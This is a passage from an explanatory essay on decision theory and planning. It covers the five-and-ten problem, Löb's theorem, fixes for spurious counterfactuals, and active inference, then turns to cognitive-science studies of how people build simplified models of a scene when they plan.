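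### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that cares only about money can take either a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill. It knows the code of its world, which pays out whatever the agent takes, and its own code, which it can obtain by Kleene's construction. Let $A$ be the bill it takes and $U$ the payoff. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the agent decides as follows.

1. It spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if $A=5$ then $U=x$, and if $A=10$ then $U=y$", where $x$ and $y$ can be 0, 5 or 10.
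2. If it finds a proof in which $x$ is greater than $y$, it takes the 5.
3. Otherwise it takes the 10.

If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the 5, even though no such proof should exist, since the 10 is worth more. This result follows from two facts about logic.

One problem is the vacuous conditional. In standard logic, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false, so it is true whenever P is false. If the agent takes the 5, then "if $A=10$ then $U=0$" and "if $A=10$ then $U=1{,}000{,}000$" are both true.

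The other is Löb's theorem. Writing $\Box S$ for "$S$ is provable", it states that

$$\text{if } \Box(\Box S\rightarrow S),\ \text{then } \Box S.$$

A system that can prove "if $S$ is provable, then $S$ is true" can therefore prove $S$ itself, so it can prove this implication only for sentences that it can prove anyway. The journal Inference calls this surprising. If the axioms are sound, everything provable is true, so one might expect the system to prove the implication for every sentence.

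Now let $S$ be the statement "if $A=5$ then $U=5$, and if $A=10$ then $U=0$". The agent can reason about its own code like this:

1. Suppose that $S$ is provable.
2. Then my search will find a proof in which $x$ is greater than $y$, so I will take the 5.
3. The world pays what I take, so $U=5$, and the first half of $S$ is true.
4. I will not take the 10, so the second half of $S$ is vacuously true.
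5. Therefore, if $S$ is provable, $S$ is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, $S$ is provable.

The search then finds a proof of $S$, and the agent takes the 5. Each line of the proof is valid, and $S$ is true. The agent's mistake is to use the second half of $S$ as a forecast of what taking the 10 would have paid. A longer search doesn't help, because it only makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

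*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects to the second line on the grounds that a proof can exist without being the first one the agent finds. If the agent acts on the first proof of any kind, an earlier proof in favour of the 10 would end the search. The agent above would still fail, because it changes its default only for a proof that favours the 5. But that makes the example lopsided, and Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated". An agent that treats both options alike and acts on the shortest proof would take the 10 in this simple world. It would still fail in a world whose code is harder to analyse, because the proof for the 10 gets longer with the code, while the spurious proof for the 5 hardly does.

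Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, worked out exactly when a more general agent fails. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which evaluates whole policies in advance.) The agent has a halting oracle, so it can determine whether any given statement is provable. For each bill it tries the possible payoffs in a fixed order and keeps the first one for which it can prove the conditional. Let $f_5$ and $f_{10}$ be the payoffs it tries first for the two bills. If ties go to the 10, the agent takes the 5 exactly when

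$$f_{10}<5\quad\text{and}\quad f_{10}<f_5.$$

If the agent starts with a payoff of 5 for the smaller bill and 0 for the larger, it takes the 5. It takes the 10 if it starts with a payoff of 10 for the larger bill. Its choice therefore depends on the order of a list, which has no bearing on the money. The agent is vulnerable because it knows this order and can predict which proof it would find.

The failure also depends on comparing actions. Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, notes that an agent avoids it if it only needs a proof that some action reaches a fixed target, say at least 7 dollars. Such an agent reasons only about the action it takes, so none of its conditionals is vacuous. But someone has to choose the target, and with a target of 4 dollars the agent might take the 5-dollar bill instead of the 10. The problem returns if the agent instead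 has a default action and departs from it only for a provably better one, because it must then compare actions again.

### Withholding the self-prediction

The spurious proof goes through the claim that the agent will not take the 10, so one repair stops the agent from proving any such claim before it chooses. Vladimir Nesov proposed a rule to this effect, and Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, built it into an agent:

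1. If you can prove that you will not take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, find a provable payoff for each action.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

The first step is known as playing chicken with the universe. If the agent could prove that it won't take the 10, it would take the 10, and its proof system would have proved something false. So if the system is sound, no such proof exists. This also rules out a proof that taking the 10 pays 0, because the agent can prove that taking it pays 10, and the two proofs together would prove that it doesn't take the 10.

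The agent gets the right answer but has to keep itself ignorant. Benson-Tilsen calls this deliberate sabotage of the agent's self-knowledge, and doubts whether an agent able to edit its code would keep the rule. This sabotage may still be unavoidable for agents of this type. Of the search orders Benson-Tilsen studied, only those that start with a payoff at least as high as any possible one guarantee the best action, and starting there has the same effect as playing chicken. The rule also requires an oracle that no computer can supply, and is difficult to extend to probabilities.

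Later logic-based agents get the five-and-ten problem right without the rule, but they can choose badly in other problems because of Löb's theorem. In *Troll Bridge*, an agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. Crossing a bridge is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, if the agent crosses and its axioms are inconsistent. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing pays −10. If it crossed anyway, it must also have proved a better payoff for crossing. Its axioms would then be inconsistent, so the troll would blow up the bridge and crossing would pay −10. The agent can therefore prove that if "crossing pays −10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove that crossing pays −10. It stays put, although its axioms may be consistent and the bridge safe.

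*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* discusses a less drastic way to withhold self-knowledge, which is to erase some of what the agent knows about itself before it compares actions. What it still knows is then consistent with its being any of several different agents. If the delivery robot forgets how it ranks its routes, it can no longer derive which one it will take. The hard part is deciding what to erase. If the robot also forgot how badly it steers, it could consider the narrow door but would overrate it.

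### Acting at random now and then

It isn't enough for the agent to be slightly unsure of itself, even though any probability above zero makes the conditional well defined. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that is 95% sure it faces a five-and-ten problem can run through the whole spurious argument within that 95%. Well-defined conditionals can also be misleading. Suppose the builder has widened the door, so that the short route is worth 5.3 points and the corridor 4. The robot takes the corridor except on one trip in a thousand, when a fault scrambles its steering, sends it at the door and leaves it jammed. Given that it goes through the door, it correctly expects −10. But that is the result when its steering fails, and to choose a route the robot needs to know what would happen if it drove through the door in working order.

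Real experiments can correct such errors, as they do in Kim and Lee's agents. The agent must not be able to foresee these experiments, or it could treat them as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. One way to prevent this is for the agent to take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

A learning agent that doesn't experiment can keep false beliefs about the bill it leaves behind. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows this for an agent that uses logical induction. A logical inductor works like a betting market in which traders with bad predictions lose money. But a bet on what the agent would get by taking the 10 is void if it takes the 5, so a trader with absurd views about the 10 loses nothing, as the discussion of Garrabrant's post makes clear.

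Besides the risks of acting at random, experiments have a subtler problem: they show what happens when the agent does something unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it does the same thing as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. If the applicant steals only as a random experiment, the theft may go unpredicted and unpunished, so the applicant learns that stealing is profitable. But the interviewer would not hire an applicant whose regular policy was to steal.

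Bell, Linsefors and colleagues prove a related limit for agents that learn the value of each action and favour the one with the highest value. If the environment responds to the agent's policy, the agent can settle only on a policy whose actions are all optimal given that policy. If an honest guard could always gain from a single theft, acting honestly isn't optimal given an honest policy, so the agent can't settle on honesty even if honest guards earn the most.

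An environment can also make experiments themselves harmful. In the version of the troll problem that *Musings on Exploration* describes, staying is worth 0.5 and crossing is worth 1, but the troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses as an experiment, leaving the agent with 0. An agent that learns about crossing only from experiments will therefore stay. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* dismisses this as an unfair test of a learning agent. That seems right for a delivery robot, since a door behaves the same whether or not the robot is experimenting. The example of the guard's interviewer is harder to dismiss, because people do treat a lapse differently from a habit.

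### Replacing the action by intervention

An agent can evaluate an action without reasoning about what choosing it would imply about itself. In *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, the agent builds a copy of itself that is identical except that it outputs a fixed action in the present situation. The agent then calculates what that copy would receive. A copy fixed to take the 10 does so regardless of what the original agent can prove, so it receives 10, and Löb's theorem can't be used to derive a spurious counterfactual.

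The post illustrates this with a professor who considers slashing his own car's tyres. He is sensible, so if he slashed them, he must have had an excellent reason, perhaps a need to avoid going somewhere. This reasoning makes slashing the tyres look wise. He should instead ask what would happen if he slashed them now, given the reasons he actually has. He would then be unable to drive to work.

This restores the planning loop's free input in a model that contains the agent. A commenter on the post noted that it amounts to the "do" operator of causal reasoning, which sets a variable directly and cuts its links to whatever would normally determine it. The expected return $\mathbb E[r\mid \mathrm{do}(\text{door})]$ is therefore defined even if the robot is certain to take the corridor. This fix is enough for most robots.

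Problems arise when something else in the world depends on the agent's program. Take the prisoner's dilemma again, with the same payoffs as for the twins, but let each player read the other's code. The opponent cooperates only if its cooperation is what makes the other player cooperate. A copy with a fixed choice never responds to anything, so the opponent defects against it. The agent therefore predicts 0 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting. It defects and gets 1, where mutual cooperation would have paid 2. (Löb's theorem can help here: two programs that each cooperate on finding a proof that the other will cooperate do end up cooperating.)

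*A rephrasing of and footnote to an embedded agency proposal*, by the same author, acknowledges this drawback. It proposes the further assumption that agents reading each other's code should not distinguish a choice fixed in advance from one made on the spot. It also notes that the prediction depends heavily on how the opponent is built. A designer who controls all the programs could enforce that assumption, but an agent that meets unfamiliar agents can't rely on it.

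The agent also has to know where in its model to intervene. Suppose the building's lift runs a copy of the delivery robot's code to predict which floor the robot will go to. If the robot changes only its own body's action in the model, the model will show the lift waiting on the wrong floor. The robot must also find the lift's copy and change the action there. Demski and Garrabrant observe that most of the work is dividing the world into an agent and an environment with an agent-shaped hole. People who describe a decision problem from outside have already made this division for the agent.

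### Treating the simulated self as someone else

People seldom get stuck this way. A cook is almost certain that they won't put a hand on a hot stove, yet knows in detail what it would be like. That knowledge helps keep the probability low, because it leads the cook to watch where the stove is, wear gloves and turn off the heat afterwards. If people couldn't imagine actions they were almost certain not to take, the cook would have no reason to take these precautions.

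One explanation, proposed in 2026, is that agents represent their counterfactual selves as if they were other agents. The cook can be sure she won't touch the stove and still simulate a person very like her who does, just as she can imagine a careless guest touching it. This involves no contradiction because her certainty and her simulation are about different people. If this is right, planning requires no machinery for modeling the self beyond what an agent already uses to predict others.

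The idea also fits cases in which people do treat their later selves as partly separate. Someone who sets an alarm has to guess how sleepy they will be in the morning, and may put the clock out of reach because they expect to want to stay in bed. The robot that recharges before leaving, in case it follows its habit at the junction, treats its later self in much the same way.

The proposal's author admits that it moves the problem rather than solving it, because it leaves open how an agent embedded in the world comes to treat anything as external, let alone itself. Intervention at least specifies what to change, whereas this proposal still needs a rule for which facts the imagined person shares with the real one. If the imagined cook has fireproof hands, the simulation is useless, but if she shares every fact about the real cook, including that she won't touch the stove, the contradiction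 returns.

### Deliberation against self-prediction

Philosophers have debated whether a deliberating agent can assign probabilities to its own options. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that a decision theory should contain no probabilities for the acts an agent is choosing between. Isaac Levi defended a similar position, which he summarized as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

One of their arguments starts from the idea that a person's probabilities show in the bets she is willing to make. Suppose a woman would normally take a 10-dollar bill over a 5-dollar bill, and someone offers to sell her a ticket that pays 100 dollars if she takes the 5. If she buys the ticket for $c$ dollars and takes the 5, she ends up with $105-c$ dollars, which is more than 10 whenever $c$ is below 95. If her willingness to pay almost 95 dollars showed her probability, she would be about 95% sure to take the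 5. But without the ticket she would never take it. The price she is willing to pay reflects what she can gain by taking the 5 and doesn't measure how likely she thought she was to take it.

Levi's other argument resembles the five-and-ten problem. Suppose an agent is certain that she will choose rationally and knows what she values. She can then infer that she won't take the 5. For Levi, an act that an agent is certain she won't perform is not an option for her. So only the 10 is left, and the advice to take the best option rules nothing out. Levi concluded that an agent can't have a real choice if she is certain in advance that she will choose rationally.

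James Joyce replied in 2002 that beliefs about one's own acts are legitimate but unusual. The woman can base her belief that she will take the 10 on her decision to take it, so she doesn't need evidence from past behaviour. The belief also doesn't interfere with her reasoning, because causal decision theory evaluates each act by what it would cause, however probable the act is. Alan Hájek objected to the betting argument in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), arguing that offering a bet can disturb many other probabilities too, and no one infers that those don't exist. It would also be strange for her to have a probability for taking the 10 before she starts to deliberate, lose it while she thinks and regain it when she has decided.

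Brian Skyrms went further and used such probabilities in deliberation itself. In *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), an agent starts with a probability for each act, calculates how good each act looks given those probabilities, shifts probability towards the better ones and calculates again. Deliberation ends when the probabilities stop changing.

The replies succeed against a general ban, but Levi's warning still applies to agents that evaluate actions by conditioning on them. Self-AIXI predicts its present action but avoids this problem, because it stipulates the action it is evaluating and uses its self-model only for later steps. A five-and-ten agent doesn't separate the two, so its knowledge of what it will do affects its estimate of the other bill's value.

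### "Could" as a label in a search

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Possibility and Could-ness* (2008) that "could" describes how a decision procedure works and does not require the future to be undetermined. In this sense, a deterministic program could have taken an option even if it was always going to take another. A planner starts by marking its available moves as reachable. It follows their consequences in its model, marks the resulting situations as reachable too, compares them, and outputs the first move toward the best one. "The robot could have gone through the door" means that its search marked the far side of the door as reachable, and that the robot would have gone there if the search had ranked it highest.

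Determinism is not a problem for this account, because the search is part of what determines the outcome. The robot takes the corridor because it compared the corridor with the door. It can compare them without assigning the door a probability, but it can't skip the comparison even if the result is already fixed. The search can also wrongly label a place as reachable. If it labels the top of a staircase as reachable but the robot has only wheels, the robot could not have gone there.

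The account explains which outcomes an agent considers, but not how it should work out what follows from each. Slepnev's logic-based agents were an attempt to make "could" precise by replacing the label with a proof of "if I take this action, I get this payoff". The agent in the five-and-ten problem marks both bills as reachable and still takes the smaller one. A search needs a way to work out an option's consequences that does not depend on whether the search will choose that option. Ordinary planners have this because their designers made the action an input.

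### Acting to make a prediction true

An agent's predictions of its own choices have so far been a problem, but they are central to active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. In this theory, an agent acts to make its observations match its predictions. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and reflexes move the arm until those sensations arrive. The prediction replaces the motor command, which Grush's emulator needs before it can predict anything.

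The cook fits this picture well. She predicts that her hand will stay unburned, and she acts to keep that prediction true.

But accuracy alone can't select a good prediction over a bad one, as the robot that does whatever it expects to do has already shown. In active inference, the choice comes from a second set of probabilities $p(o)$, which represent how often the agent "expects" each outcome $o$ in the sense of preferring it. In simplified form, leaving out a term for ambiguous observations, the agent favours the plan $\pi$ with the lowest value of

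$$G(\pi)=\sum_o q(o\mid\pi)\,\ln\frac{q(o\mid\pi)}{p(o)},$$

where $q(o\mid\pi)$ is the probability of the outcome if the agent follows the plan. Suppose the robot's preferences give 0.9 to reaching the dock and 0.1 to jamming. The original narrow door, with its 40% chance of a jam, scores 0.31. The corridor, which never jams, scores 0.11 and wins.

The robot has to simulate choosing the door before it can reject that option, so active inference still needs action counterfactuals. Active inference avoids the division by zero by treating the plan as a variable that the robot can set. The robot uses the plans' scores to predict which plan it will follow, so this prediction can't distort the comparison between them.

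Writing preferences as predictions can also make the robot match a preferred rate of jams when it should avoid them. After the builder widens the door, that route jams exactly 10% of the time, which is the preferred rate, and so scores a perfect 0. The robot then prefers it to the corridor even if both routes take equally long. The designer can prevent this by setting the preferred probability of a jam close to zero, which amounts to telling the robot that jams are bad.

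A related proposal defines an agent's goals as the events to which its self-model assigns a high probability but that will happen only if the agent acts to bring them about. Reaching the dock is a goal of the robot because the robot expects to be there and can't get there by standing still. Under this definition, an observer can identify an agent's goals from its self-model without finding a separate list of rewards.

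The definition fits bad habits equally well. The robot that usually turns off towards the spare charger expects to arrive there, and arrives only because it drives there, so the detour counts as a goal even if the robot gives it a low score. The five-and-ten agent expects to have 5 dollars, and will have them only if it takes the 5-dollar bill, so by this definition its goal is to have 5 dollars, and it succeeds. Calling that a mistake requires a standard that ranks 10 dollars above 5 regardless of what the agent expects to do. Evolution, a designer or a learned reward can supply the standard, but applying it still requires an estimate of what the agent would have received by taking the other bill.

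## Choosing which parts of the world to simulate

A planner that can evaluate any action must still decide how much of the world to include in each simulation. Suppose the delivery robot has to cross a storeroom with 100 objects, and its world model checks every pair of objects for collisions at each simulated step. That is 4,950 checks per step, or about 4.5 million for 30 rollouts of 30 steps. With only five objects in the model, the same rollouts take 9,000 checks. Most of the extra checks are between objects the robot will never touch, such as two boxes on a shelf.

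People have a tighter limit, because they can keep only a handful of items in mind at once, yet they find their way through cluttered kitchens without much trouble. They seem to plan on a construal, a simplified version of the situation that contains only some of its objects. In older theories in psychology and artificial intelligence, the planner has a complete model of the situation and saves effort by trying fewer action sequences, as when a chess player looks only a few moves ahead. But a chess player can also ignore most of the pieces. A planner can combine the two methods by searching selectively within a construal.

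A planner could work out the best construal before it simulates anything, build one up as the simulation runs, or learn from experience which objects to select.

### Value-guided construal

In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021, published in *Nature* in 2022), Ho, Abel and colleagues worked out what the best construal would be. They begin with a Jorge Luis Borges story about mapmakers whose map is as large as the country it shows, so no one can use it. A good map leaves out whatever its user doesn't need, so a cyclist and a driver need different maps of the same town.

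In their model, the agent knows a list of cause-effect relationships $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_N$, such as "walking into the couch stops you". A construal $c$ is a subset of this list. It gives the agent a simplified world model:

$$\hat p_c(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_{\phi\in c}\phi(s,a,s').$$

Each $\phi$ rates how well the next state $s'$ fits one relationship, given the state $s$ and action $a$. The agent multiplies the ratings for each possible next state, then divides by $Z$, the total over all next states, so the results add up to 1. If $c$ leaves out an obstacle, the virtual agent passes through it.

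The agent then finds the best plan $\pi_c$ in this simplified world. The value of the representation is

$$\text{VOR}(c)=U(\pi_c)-|c|,$$

where $|c|$ is the number of relationships in the construal and $U(\pi_c)$ is the return that the plan earns in the real task, with every obstacle in place. A plan can therefore look excellent in its own construal and still score badly.

The relationships can also concern the agent itself. For example, the delivery robot tends to drift and jam in the narrow door. If it leaves this fact out of its construal, it chooses the door and earns 0.2 points on average. If it includes the fact, it takes the corridor and earns 4. The gain of 3.8 points exceeds the 1-point penalty for including the fact, so the fact belongs in the construal. After the builder widens the door, the robot should use it whether or not it considers drifting. The fact is still true, but including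 it gains nothing, so the best construal omits it.

### What people notice in a maze

Ho and colleagues tested the model with mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. Each maze had fixed, plus-shaped walls in the middle and seven obstacles that changed from trial to trial. In the first experiment, 161 people moved a dot through twelve of these mazes. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle at any point.

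For each maze, the model assigns every obstacle a probability of being in the construal. To get these probabilities, the simulated planner chooses among construals at random, with a strong preference for better ones. At the setting the researchers fixed in advance, a construal that scores one point higher than another is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen. The researchers then split the 84 obstacles by whether the model's probability was above one half, and separately by whether people's average awareness was above one half. The two splits agreed well above chance, with a correlation of about 0.52.

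Awareness ratings depend on people's ability to report their own thinking, so a later experiment tested memory directly. It used four "critical" mazes, in which some obstacles mattered for choosing a route but lay far from the best one. The obstacles disappeared once a person began to move, so people had to plan in advance. People then saw one obstacle in its true place and another in a place that had been empty, and had to pick the real one. The model predicted both how often people picked correctly and how confident they were.

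Someone might remember an obstacle simply because they looked at it or passed close to it, so the researchers used two control groups. One group saw the same patterns for the same length of time while waiting for a red dot to appear. The other followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along an earlier participant's route, so they made the same moves without planning them. The model still helped predict the planners' memory after the researchers accounted for what both control groups remembered.

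In another version, people couldn't see the obstacles until they moved the mouse over them. This made part of their planning observable, and the model predicted which obstacles they uncovered and how long they looked.

The researchers also compared value-guided construal with ten other explanations, including distance from the route and the by-products of an ordinary search through action sequences. They removed each predictor in turn from a combined statistical model and measured how much worse the fit became. Distance from the route mattered more than value-guided construal for awareness ratings on the first set of mazes. In the first experiment, removing distance raised the error score by 1,080, compared with 499 for value-guided construal. Value-guided construal mattered most when people had to uncover the obstacles in those mazes with the mouse, and on every measure in the critical mazes.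 For memory accuracy in the critical mazes, removing it raised the error score by 112, compared with 6 for the next best predictor. The critical mazes are better evidence because they separate obstacles that matter from obstacles that are merely close to the route.

People still deviate systematically from the model. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (da Silva Castanheira, Shea and Fleming, 2025) reanalysed two of these data sets and added a new eye-tracking experiment. People who were aware of one obstacle tended to be aware of its nearest neighbours too, and less aware of distant obstacles, even after the analysis controlled for how useful each obstacle was. Their construals were closer to the model's when the useful obstacles lay mostly on one side of the maze. This suggests that attention works partly like a spotlight that lights up a whole region, including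 useless objects, whereas the formula treats each object separately.

### The cost of finding the best simplification

Value-guided construal defines a good construal, but an agent can't easily use the definition to find one. A maze with seven obstacles has $2^7=128$ possible construals, and a scene with 64 objects has about $1.8\times10^{19}$. Ho and colleagues got their predictions by going through every construal of every maze. They say this is not a theory of how people find construals.

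Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, point to a more basic problem that remains even if there are few construals to compare. To calculate $U(\pi_c)$ exactly, the planner has to run the plan in a simulation that contains everything, which is the work the construal was supposed to save. For instance, the delivery robot can discover that ignoring its drift would lose it 3.8 points only by calculating the true value of the door with the drift included.

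An agent can avoid the paradox by estimating a construal's value instead of calculating it. It might rely on experience with similar tasks, but such estimates don't easily carry over to new tasks. It might also try several construals within a time limit, but it wastes the simulations it runs on the construals it rejects.

### Building the construal during the simulation

The Just-in-Time model avoids choosing a construal in advance. It starts with almost nothing and adds an object only when the simulation is about to run into it. The name comes from manufacturing, where a factory that works this way has parts delivered shortly before it needs them. The planner repeats four steps:

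1. Simulate. The virtual agent takes the next step of its current plan, in a model that contains only the objects encoded so far.
2. Look ahead. The planner checks the next part of the simulated path against the visible scene.
3. Encode. If an object is in the way, the planner adds it to the construal. In a maze, it then plans a new route from the virtual agent's present position.
4. Forget. The planner drops objects at random, and is more likely to drop those it hasn't needed for some time. A decay parameter $\gamma$ controls this, and at $\gamma=0$ the planner forgets nothing.

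Suppose the delivery robot has to get from S to G in a storeroom with four objects, A to D. It can move one square at a time, but not diagonally.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 | Column 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 5 | D | D | | | B | |
| Row 4 | | | | | B | |
| Row 3 | S | | A | | | G |
| Row 2 | | | A | | | |
| Row 1 | | | | C | C | |

At first, the construal contains only the robot and its goal, so the robot plans to drive straight along row 3. The virtual robot moves to column 2. The planner looks ahead, finds A in the next square, encodes it and plans again. The shortest way round A is through row 4, so the virtual robot moves up and then right to column 4, where the planner finds B in the next square. It encodes B and plans a route back down to row 3 and on to the goal.

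The whole route takes seven steps, and no shorter one exists. The planner searched for a route three times and never encoded C or D. It may have forgotten A before it reached the goal, but that would have done no harm because it had already passed A.

Value-guided construal selects the same two objects but requires more computation. Suppose a plan loses 1 point per step, or scores −100 if it runs into an ignored object, and each object in the construal subtracts another point. If the robot goes straight on whenever two routes are equally short, representing A alone leads it into B, for a total of −101. Representing A and B gives −7 − 2 = −9, and representing all four objects gives −11. A planner that goes through every construal has to make 16 plans and test each one in the complete storeroom to establish that −9 is the best value.

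Just-in-Time planning has its own disadvantage. Each new plan starts from the virtual robot's current position, so if the virtual robot has entered a dead end, the route includes the way back out. A planner that took the whole storeroom into account from the start would have avoided the dead end.

### Where the two models disagree

The models make different predictions in two kinds of case. In the first, an object blocks only one of several equally promising routes. Suppose the robot in the storeroom flips a coin whenever two moves look equally good. In half of its simulations, it turns down at column 4 and never meets B. The Just-in-Time model therefore gives B a probability of one half of being included. Value-guided construal gives it a probability close to 1, because a robot that leaves out B will drive into it half the time.

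In the other kind of case, an object changes the path but not the outcome. For example, a ball might hit a peg on its way down and then roll into the bucket it would have landed in anyway. The Just-in-Time model encodes the peg because the simulated ball hits it. Value-guided construal leaves the peg out because the prediction is the same without it.

Chen and colleagues reanalysed the maze data from Ho and colleagues and then built a falling-ball task. People saw a ball above an arrangement of obstacles, predicted where it would land, and sometimes had to pick an obstacle's true position afterwards. The model simulated the ball's fall with random variation in its starting position and in each bounce, and the planner encoded any obstacle the simulated ball came close to. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's behaviour.

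| What the researchers measured | Just-in-Time | Value-guided construal |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for obstacles in the critical mazes | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Which hidden obstacles people uncovered, first set of mazes | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Which hidden obstacles people uncovered, critical mazes | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Memory for obstacles under a falling ball | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| The same, in scenes designed to separate the models | 0.84 | −0.65 |

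The memory result for the mazes hardly favours either model, because their predictions for those mazes correlate at 0.95. The differences are much larger for hidden obstacles, but that task suits the Just-in-Time model. People who see an obstacle only after uncovering it can't choose a construal from the full scene. They have to discover obstacles one at a time, as the model does, even if they might plan differently with the whole maze in view.

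The experiment in the last row provides the strongest evidence. Chen and colleagues showed 50 participants scenes built around the two kinds of disagreement. In some scenes, the ball was certain to hit an obstacle that made almost no difference to where it landed. In others, the ball would hit an obstacle only about half the time, but hitting it would send the ball into a different bucket. People remembered the first kind of obstacle better. The Just-in-Time model predicted this with settings carried over from the previous experiment, while value-guided construal predicted the opposite.

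So people don't balance usefulness against complexity as well as the maze results suggested. They use memory on objects that turn out not to matter, probably because they can't tell that an object doesn't matter until they have simulated the collision.

Two further experiments make it unlikely that people simply remember what they looked at. In one, some obstacles were only painted on the background, and the ball passed through them. People remembered these less well than solid obstacles in the same positions. The other used pairs of scenes with a teleporter, where the ball vanished at an entrance and reappeared at an exit. Swapping the two left the scene looking almost the same but sent the ball past different obstacles. People picked the true position of obstacles the ball hit 69% of the time, and did no better than chance on the others.

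The evidence for the forgetting step is weaker. In the falling-ball task, the decay parameter that best fit people's memory rounded to 0.0, so the model did about as well without forgetting. The model did need some forgetting to fit the maze memory data.

### How much the Just-in-Time model saves

To measure efficiency, Chen and colleagues generated 40 mazes of 10 by 10 squares, with 5 to 10 objects in each, and scored each planning method $A$ by

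$$V(A)=\mathbb E[U(A)]-\alpha\,C_{\text{computation}}(A)-\beta\,C_{\text{representation}}(A).$$

Here $U(A)$ is minus the length of the route the method finds. The computation term counts the positions the search examines, and the representation term counts the objects in the construal. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each term matters. The comparison models were a planner that always includes every object, one that includes a random selection, and a version of value-guided construal adapted to the same kind of search. The Just-in-Time model ran with forgetting switched off.

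The Just-in-Time planner had the highest score for most combinations of weights. Value-guided construal scored highest when computation had no weight and represented objects had little, as its definition assumes. The planner that includes everything scored highest when computation had a high weight and represented objects had a low one. That makes sense, because it searches once, while the Just-in-Time planner searches again after every obstacle it discovers.

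The Just-in-Time planner also represented fewer objects on average than value-guided construal. In one maze, the best fixed construal contained every object, because leaving out any of them could trap some plan forever. The Just-in-Time planner needed only about half the objects on a typical run, because it has to handle only the obstacles on the route it is currently simulating and never proves that the others don't matter.

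These savings depend on two features of the tasks. Objects affect the virtual agent only when it is close to them, so the person can find everything relevant with a quick look along the simulated path. The scene also stays in view during planning, so the person can use it as an external memory at any time.

A delivery robot could easily meet a problem without these features. Suppose a door at the far end of the corridor opens only if someone presses a button next to the robot's starting point. The simulated robot passes the button without touching it, so nothing prompts the planner to encode it. When the simulated robot reaches the door, searching nearby won't reveal the button. The robot needs to know in advance that a door may be opened by a distant button.

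Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their scenes are also static, have one obvious object to track and contain only a few relevant obstacles. They suggest that a similar search could run over remembered or imagined scenes, and that people in familiar places may combine this search with learned construals. Someone planning a walk through their home town can start from known landmarks before simulating any of the route.

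### Learning what to select

A neural network can learn from experience which objects to include, so the planner doesn't have to work it out each time. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2021) built such a planner in *A Consciousness-Inspired Planning Agent for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They call it consciousness-inspired because they designed it to handle only a few items at a time, as one theory says conscious processing does.

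Their agent represents the world as a set of objects, each with a list of features and a position. In the main experiments, the objects are the 64 squares of an 8 by 8 grid. For each simulated action, the agent predicts the next state in three stages.

1. Selection. The network compares every object with a set of learned queries that depend on the candidate action, and gives each object a weight. It keeps the $k$ largest weights, sets the others to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The result is a small "bottleneck" set, with room for eight objects in the main version.
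2. Prediction. The network predicts how the objects in the bottleneck will change, and predicts the reward and whether the task will end from these objects alone.
3. Pasting back. A second round of attention copies the changes back into the full set of 64 objects, which becomes the starting point for the next simulated step.

The selection stage keeps the $k$ largest weights, rescales them to sum to 1, and sets the rest to zero. If four objects have weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and $k$ is 2, the new weights are 0.625, 0.375, 0 and 0. Ordinary attention would let the last two objects slightly influence the prediction, so a change in an irrelevant object could still disturb it. Unlike the selection stage, SubjectZero's attention block adds information about objects to the whole scene without removing anything.

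The selection also depends on the action, so the construal can change at every step of a rollout. For example, the square in front of the agent affects what happens next if the agent moves forward, but not if it turns on the spot.

The bottleneck reduces the cost of a prediction from

$$O(|s|^2 d)\quad\text{to}\quad O(|s|\,|c|\,d),$$

where $|s|$ is the number of objects in the full state, $|c|$ the number in the bottleneck, and $d$ the length of the list that describes each object. The notation $O(\cdot)$ gives the rate at which the cost grows and ignores constant factors. Without a bottleneck, the network relates every object to every other. With 64 objects and a bottleneck of eight, $|s|^2$ is 4,096 and $|s||c|$ is 512, an eighth as much. With 1,000 objects, the ratio would be 125 to 1.

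Zhao and colleagues were more interested in whether the agent could handle worlds it had never seen. The agent had to reach a goal without stepping into lava, and every episode used a new random layout. During training, it started on the left or right edge and had to cross to the other side, with lava on about 35% of the available squares. In the tests, it could not learn any further and had to cross from top to bottom or bottom to top, with lava on 25%, 35%, 45% or 55% of the available squares.

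In the type of world used for training, the planner with a bottleneck did no better than the same planner without one, or than an agent that didn't plan at all. In unfamiliar worlds, it did best at every level of difficulty, across 20 independent training runs. A bottleneck therefore seems to help the model learn rules that hold everywhere, such as what happens when the agent steps into lava, and ignore the layouts in which it learned them.

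Another comparison shows that the timing of simulation also matters. One agent used a perfect model of the training worlds to generate extra practice, but did not simulate when choosing its actions. In the unfamiliar worlds, it did not do significantly better than agents that had never had a model. Practice on simulated copies of familiar worlds improved its habits only for those worlds.

The agent gets around the paradox by learning to select during training, which took 2.5 million steps of experience. The test worlds followed the same rules as the training worlds, so the results don't show that the agent could select well among unfamiliar kinds of object. The grid supplied the objects ready-made, whereas a robot with a camera would first have to divide the image into objects. The researchers also note that their architecture can need careful tuning for a new environment.

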